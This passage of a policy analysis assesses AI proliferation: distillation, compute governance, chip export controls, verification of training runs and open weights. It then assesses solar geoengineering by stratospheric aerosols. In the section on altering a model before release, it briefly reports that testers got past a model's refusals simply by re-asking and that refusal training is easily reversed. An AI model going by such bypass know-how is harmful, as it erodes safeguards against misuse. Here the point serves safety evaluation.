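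The most important shortcut is probably distillation, which here means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

Distillation works better for narrow skills than for broad ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the smaller model scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 33.8% on difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller but does not close it.

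### The case for governing through computing

Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing. Data and algorithms are information, so they can spread like any other file, but computing depends on physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), quoted in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), argues that computing is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain.

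Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Computing power is also excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent chips to someone, whereas nobody can take back an idea. Regulators can count the chips and estimate how much computing a training run uses, which gives them a rough idea of what a model can do before its training is finished. They also have only a few chip factories to watch.

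*The Closing Window* sets out how governments could use these properties to halt or slow frontier development. They would ban training runs above a set size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The controls would have to work before a dangerous model exists, because a model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

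### The case that spread defeats it

Kembery argues that this approach rests on assumptions that may not last, and that five developments could undermine it: smaller models, hidden models, improvements added after training, training spread across many sites, and open weights. He cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. If that holds, training a model as good as the best of 2024 could cost about as much as a family car by 2029.

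Rules based on the size of a training run have already become less reliable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeds that threshold, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index but falls below the threshold, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. It scores almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and probably used about eleven times as much computing. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but would then have to monitor many more developers.

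Developers can also improve a model's answers without a new training run by letting it work on each problem for longer. A limit on training does not cover this, but governments can still partly control it, because running a large model for a long time also takes many chips, which may be in data centres they already monitor.

The two sides are mostly talking about different models. Controls on computing can work for the newest and most expensive models, which few developers have enough chips to build, but they become less effective for any given capability over time. *The Closing Window* accepts this, and rates both continued progress in efficiency and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. It considers weak enforcement and a country's refusal to accept inspections reversible, because governments could change their minds. Controls on computing therefore give governments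 time to act, probably a few years rather than decades.

### How chip controls have fared

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers partly avoided the restrictions by renting chips in other Asian countries. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed new models because it had less access to chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The article suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

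That has not happened on Raschka's measure, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December. But Moonshot had released the model in October, so the effect of the tighter rules may appear only in later models. That effect will be hard to isolate, because American companies have also been making distillation more difficult. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before an answer.

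China is still well behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia using chips from China's Huawei has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The hardest part to replace is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

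The controls have thus delayed China, but they have also encouraged a domestic substitute, as the American fuel cutoff did in Argentina. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If China succeeds, the supply chain will have a second centre, and restricting it will require China's agreement as well.

China's commerce ministry has also proposed export controls on a range of AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The rules could let the government stop a particular model from leaving the country, but as drafted they would do little to restrict the main way Chinese models spread.

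### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

If China and the United States did want to limit AI, each would need to know what the other was training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a fairly modest agreement in which both countries would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow them to be monitored. This would reduce the risk of surprise without capping anyone's capabilities. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips.

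Daley worries that the same records would also reveal secrets. A rival could use the timing of training runs and breakdowns to work out how a company conducts experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. AI makes this worse because it can combine scraps of information with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A country must also consider what future systems might learn from records its rival has stored.

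The two quantities used earlier for arms control can illustrate this. *N* is the least monitoring needed to catch a serious violation, and *T* is the most that the inspected country will tolerate. Suppose that *N* is 4 and *T* is 5, so a deal is possible. Better analysis lets inspectors learn more from each record, which reduces *N* to 3. But for the same reason, the inspected country now tolerates only 2, so a deal is no longer possible.

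Politics can then widen the gap. Daley describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, as well as the science. Opponents of a ban could point to any conceivable way of cheating and demand more inspections. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could make similar demands, which would raise *N* and make the other side more worried about spying.

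Daley shows that this could happen but not that it usually would. Better monitoring helps whenever it reduces *N* by more than it reduces *T*. Daley therefore wants "filterable" monitoring systems, which would separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they had collected. Cryptography may make this possible, for example by confirming that a run stayed below the limit without revealing what it was for. Nobody knows yet whether such a system would withstand a determined government.

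Daley also recommends that countries test methods together before they negotiate, as scientists did for nuclear tests. That work took two decades, which is far too long for AI. Monitoring also has to be fast, because a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the weights provides no useful warning.

### Altering a model before release

An owner who intends to publish a model's weights can still make the model safer first. Moonshot, for example, removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, and says this made the model somewhat worse at hacking.

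Removing the material from the training data is a better precaution than training the model to refuse harmful requests. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and its own testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. If a model never learned the material, getting past its refusals would not be enough to obtain it, although someone with the weights could try to teach it to the model.

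But the benefit was limited, since the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of this ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot would not want to remove. The same method might work better for a subject that depends more on specialised facts. The case also shows that a company will accept some loss of performance for safety, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro could still lead the open-weight field.

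### Rating containment and correction

Two ratings are needed for each stage, because publication changes both. They describe the position in December 2026.

| Stage | Containment | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weights are released | Medium | Medium to high for one model, lower for the industry |
| After the weights are released | Very low | Very low |

Before release, a handful of companies hold the weights, and the cost of training keeps most newcomers out. The rating is no higher because the weights could be stolen, customers can learn from the model's outputs, and followers usually catch up within a year.

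The owner of a closed model can correct it quickly by watching for misuse, banning users, adding safeguards, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Customers could often switch to a rival's model, so little would stop working. But the owner makes most of these decisions itself and loses money if it withdraws the model. Correcting the whole industry would be harder. Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so they commit the money before they know what the models trained there will be able to do. Heavy capital spending and long lead times are two of the features that Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible.

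After release, both ratings fall sharply. The model could still score well on some of Tucker's parameters, but cheap copying outweighs those scores. The cost of running a large model slows its mass use, but that protection shrinks each year. AISI describes the loss of control as permanent. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone use it, so the remaining options are to protect the likely targets and prepare for recovery.

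Publication is therefore the step that most deserves a review beforehand. American policy has so far done nearly the reverse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. Reviews would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models, which let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Reviewing only the few models near the frontier could limit that loss.

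### Will every capability end up in everyone's hands?

Recently, open-weight models have repeatedly matched closed ones within months, which seems to support the common claim that restrictions on AI are pointless because every capability will eventually reach everyone. We can test whether this spread is inevitable by listing the conditions it requires and asking who could change them.

| Condition | Fact or choice? | Who could break it? |
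|---|---|---|
| The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling | Mostly a fact | Governments could slow it by restricting research, but probably not reverse it |
| Developers near the frontier keep publishing weights | Choice | A few companies, or the governments of China and the United States |
| Developers publish models without removing dangerous abilities | Choice | The same companies, at some cost in performance |
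| Followers can learn from the leaders' models | Mostly a choice | The leaders, by limiting access or detecting distillation |
| Ordinary users can afford to run the models | Mostly a fact | Suppliers of chips and computing, but only for a time |

Three of the five conditions depend on choices, most of them made by a few companies, which sometimes change their minds. Meta's chief executive published an essay in 2024 calling open AI "the path forward", but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and began publishing weights after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

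However, even if every company stopped publishing weights, a thief could still leak a model, and a newcomer could train an equivalent once the cost had fallen far enough. According to the table of falling costs, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million within about one and a half to five years. Restraint by the leading companies would delay the spread of a capability, but to prevent it, governments would have to control chips and research for as long as the danger lasted.

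The claim is also too broad. "Every capability" includes capabilities that require the largest computers, and the leaders will keep moving ahead as long as they have more chips. "Everyone" includes people who cannot run a large model or use its output. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, access to leading models did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks. A capability that reaches everyone after five years is also much less dangerous if defenders have had it throughout that time.

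Most of what the leading public models could do in December 2026 will probably be available in open-weight models within a year. A few companies and two governments could prevent this, but none has yet shown much sign of wanting to. Without lasting controls on chips and research, open-weight models with these capabilities are close to inevitable within a decade.

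## Worked assessment: cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C. Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate this with aircraft. In *SAI 101*, the Yale researcher Wake Smith (2023) describes it as deflecting 1–2% of incoming sunlight for decades, probably with sulphur at first. The flights would have to continue because the droplets fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Known side effects include acid rain and a slower recovery of the ozone layer.

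A cooling programme works only while somebody keeps paying for it, unlike a published frontier AI model, which keeps working for anyone who has a copy.

### What it would cost, and who could pay

Most aircraft fly no higher than about 13 km, but particles released over the tropics have to reach about 20 km to spread around the world. Physics World describes a special large-winged aircraft that Smith and Gernot Wagner of Harvard proposed for the job in 2018. They estimated that a modest programme, starting in 2033 and halving any further warming, would cost about $3.5 billion before the first flight, then an average of $2.25 billion a year for 15 years. By the end, 95 aircraft would make about 60,000 flights a year and keep the planet about 0.3°C cooler than it would otherwise be. Monitoring the effects could more than double the yearly cost.

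A larger programme would cost much more. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which would cost $14 billion at Smith and Wagner's $1,400 per tonne. Physics World puts the cost of 1°C with the same aircraft at $43 billion a year, which must assume more expensive flights or less cooling from each tonne. Smith's later paper, *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, covers three generations of aircraft and targets that range from halving future warming to returning to 2020 temperatures. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) cites that paper for a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.

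Smith and Wagner thought dozens of countries could afford their modest programme, since about 50 had military budgets above $3 billion. Far fewer could afford to cool the planet by 1°C. At $43 billion a year, that would cost the equivalent of about 5% of America's defence spending in 2023, 16% of China's and 39% of Russia's.

Deployment requires an aerospace industry as well as money. Horton and colleagues find that only ten states have the industry to build the fleet: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. A very rich company or person might have the money, but would have to buy from manufacturers that depend on their own governments and would not defy them. Smith (2024) estimates that reaching the intended cooling would take about two decades from a funded decision.

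### A fleet that nobody could hide

Sulphur is cheap and available everywhere, so the chokepoint is the aircraft, especially engines that can run for hours in such thin air. Governments would notice the fleet early, because even the modest programme would make about 4,000 flights in its first year, using planes that have no other obvious use. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology is easy to distinguish and has a narrow range of uses, so a treaty limiting it would need little intrusive inspection.

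The fleet would also need bases in both hemispheres, because cooling only one would shift the tropical rains. In Smith and Wagner's design, the bases would stretch from 30° north to 30° south, and no country spans those latitudes. A government acting alone would therefore need either much longer flights or foreign hosts, who could refuse.

### The free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on each other's efforts. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, argues that cooling has the opposite problem. If it is so cheap that countries can ignore the cost, the country that wants the most cooling, which he calls the "free driver", will add particles until it is satisfied, and everyone else must live with the result.

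Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1°C of cooling. The country that wants 1°C sets that level for all five. Weitzman gives each degree of unwanted cooling a weight of λ and each degree of missing cooling a weight of 1 − λ. He suggests a λ of 3/4, somewhat arbitrarily, because too much cooling seems more dangerous than too little.

| Cooling | Unwanted cooling, all five countries | Missing cooling, all five countries | Weighted loss |
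|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.2°C | 0.55 |
| 0.2°C | 0.2°C | 1.4°C | 0.50 |
| 0.4°C | 0.6°C | 0.8°C | 0.65 |
| 1°C | 2.8°C | 0 | 2.10 |

In this example, the free driver's choice is almost four times as bad as no cooling, but that depends on the countries' preferences. If all five wanted at least 0.8°C of cooling, 1°C would be better than none.

Weitzman proves that, in his model, a vote can produce the best level. Three quarters of the world's people would have to approve any increase, and one quarter could order a decrease. Here, four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.2°C, but only three would vote to go on to 0.4°C. He admits that the proposal is almost certainly naive, because countries rarely agree to be bound by an international vote.

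### What other countries could do about it

Weitzman's model leaves out retaliation. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, an article on a website about sunlight reflection, lists sanctions, diplomatic isolation and military strikes as possible responses. A country that acted alone would suffer these penalties immediately, while the benefits would take years and the whole world would share them.

Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could impose a rapid 1°C of cooling against strong opposition. India, for example, could hardly cool the planet if both countries objected, because its drug industry relies on Chinese ingredients and its armed forces on Russian parts. The SRM360 article is not independent support, since Horton also wrote it, but Nielsen (2025) likewise finds the United States and China powerful enough to act alone.

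Opponents might also try to cancel the cooling, for example by releasing gases that warm the planet. Weitzman assumes that this would be difficult, and says the outcome would be undefined if it were easy. In 1962 the Soviet Union made a similar threat against Project West Ford, an American plan to put millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviets said they would destroy the experiment by launching needles in the opposite direction. The United States went ahead in 1963, apparently because it did not believe the threat.

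Horton and colleagues also cite the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as evidence that an activity stops when both superpowers oppose it. But the pressure took 11 years to work on France, which announced its switch to underground tests in 1974, and 17 years on China, which switched in 1980. In the scenario Horton and colleagues consider, the fleet adds about 0.5°C of cooling per decade. After 11 years the fleet would be hiding more than half a degree of warming, and forcing it to stop would itself be dangerous.

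### Termination shock

If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would return much faster than it had built up. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, call this a termination shock if the rise is both rapid and substantial, and use a threshold of 0.2°C of extra warming per decade. It would happen only if the cooling were large, ended abruptly and did not resume. About half of the eventual warming appears within ten years, so suddenly stopping a programme becomes dangerous once it masks about 0.4°C.

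The shock would not be immediate. If e^(−t) of the material remains after *t* years, 92% is left after a month and half after about eight months. The oceans also warm slowly, so anyone who restarted the flights within a few months would prevent most of the harm. Parker and Irvine therefore think a few fairly simple policies would make a shock unlikely. Countries could keep spare aircraft, spread the bases around the world and defend them. To end the programme safely, they could phase it out over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

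The political theorist Catriona McKinnon replies in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that these policies are simple only if governments and companies trust each other for decades. A full set of spares would at least double the cost. Countries with their own backup fleets might also sabotage the main one to control the world's temperature. She thinks planning should start from the worst case, and points out that governments have failed to take climate measures they could easily afford.

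McKinnon is right that the safety of the system depends on politics. A few months is long enough to launch spare planes but far too short to build them, so somebody would have to keep paying for aircraft that might never fly. Her sabotage scenario is less convincing as a cause of termination shock, because a saboteur who wanted control would restart the flights. A war that grounded both fleets is a more plausible danger. The dispute continues. In *'Termination shock'*, published in June 2026, Pierrehumbert, Slingo and colleagues urged Guardian readers to trust experts' warnings about the risk.

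Parker and Irvine also note that if several countries can maintain the cooling, no single country can end it. This protects against the shock of a sudden stop but makes correction harder, because a country that discovered a terrible side effect could not end the programme alone. Weitzman's voting rule has a related flaw, because a quarter of the world could order a sudden decrease in cooling. The rule would need to limit how quickly the cooling could be reduced.

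### The position in 2026

Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a meaningful scale. The best-funded company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025, according to Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) puts its total funding at $75 million. Stardust is developing its own reflective particles and hopes to sell the system to governments. At $43 billion a year for 1°C of cooling, $75 million would pay for about 15 hours. A smaller company, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". It had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

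Research budgets are also small. In *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, the UK Parliament's science office (POST) counts about $340 million of funding worldwide from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. The British government does not favour deployment, but a public agency is funding five small outdoor experiments.

Some governments have tried to stop even small releases. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there, and Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have since passed their own. These bans can stop a local experiment, but they can't stop another country from operating a fleet of aircraft outside their jurisdiction.

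The UN Convention on Biological Diversity has a de facto moratorium on large-scale use of stratospheric aerosols, but IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) points out that the moratorium does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. The United States, one of the two countries best able to act alone, never ratified the convention.

Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement and an end to public funding for research, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). In *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione* (2026), Mary Church counts African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states as supporters. The Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026, but Church wants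 governments to go further. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers there read international law as pointing towards non-use.

A ban on deployment would be much easier to verify than a ban on research, which is mostly computer modelling. Stopping research would also leave governments knowing less about the side effects if one of them deployed the aerosols anyway. But experiments can create companies and careers that depend on the technology, so governments have a reason to decide early what evidence would make them stop.

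### Rating containment and correction

The ratings depend on the size of the programme. The costs and preparation times below come mainly from SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*.

| Programme | Cost | Preparation | Containment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planeload, as a stunt | About $30 million | Possible now | Very low | High, as the effect is negligible |
| Arctic flights for 0.1°C of global cooling | Billions of dollars a year | At least ten years | Medium | High |
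| Worldwide flights for 1°C | Tens of billions of dollars a year | About twenty years | High, except against the United States and China | High at first, low once it hides about 0.4°C |

The bigger worry for a worldwide programme is that mistakes would be hard to correct. Church argues that nobody can test the effects without deploying at large scale for a long time, so a harmful change in rainfall might become clear only after it was dangerous to stop the programme quickly. No international body has the power to order a halt. This would be an unusually severe form of lock-in, because the climate itself would depend on the flights. Limiting the cooling to a few tenths of a degree until scientists had studied the results would keep it possible to stop quickly.

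Cost is a poor guide to containment. Cooling the planet by 1°C for one year would cost about 2,000 times as much as Kemp's small centrifuge plant. People call this technology cheap because they compare it with cutting emissions. Even if a new aircraft cut the cost by nine tenths, containment would weaken only a little, because other countries could still see the flights and punish whoever ordered them. A way to cool the planet from a few hidden sites would weaken containment far more.

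### Will someone do it alone?

In 2021 American intelligence agencies warned of an "increasing chance that countries will unilaterally test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering" (quoted in The Wire China, 2022). People can easily go from that warning to the claim that somebody is bound to do it. The claim is already true of stunts, since Make Sunsets has released its balloons.

Worldwide cooling by one country, by contrast, fails the test for inevitability. The country would have to want it badly enough, spend about two decades building the fleet, find bases in both hemispheres, withstand the reaction and keep flying. Nearly all of these are choices, and others could interfere with most of them. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the world's temperature.

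The least certain condition is how other countries would react, because nobody knows whether the United States and China could stop each other. If neither cared much, other countries would have more freedom to act. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from these technologies. But a powerful country would probably still prefer to recruit partners, who could provide bases and share the blame. A single country could cool the whole planet, but this is avoidable and unlikely before the mid-2040s unless a government runs a crash programme.

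A polar programme is a more plausible way to act alone. It could use modified airliners such as the Boeing 777, would cost perhaps a tenth as much as 1°C of worldwide cooling, and would give other governments only about half as long to respond. Horton and colleagues deliberately exclude polar flights from their analysis, so their finding that only two countries could succeed against opposition does not apply to a polar programme.
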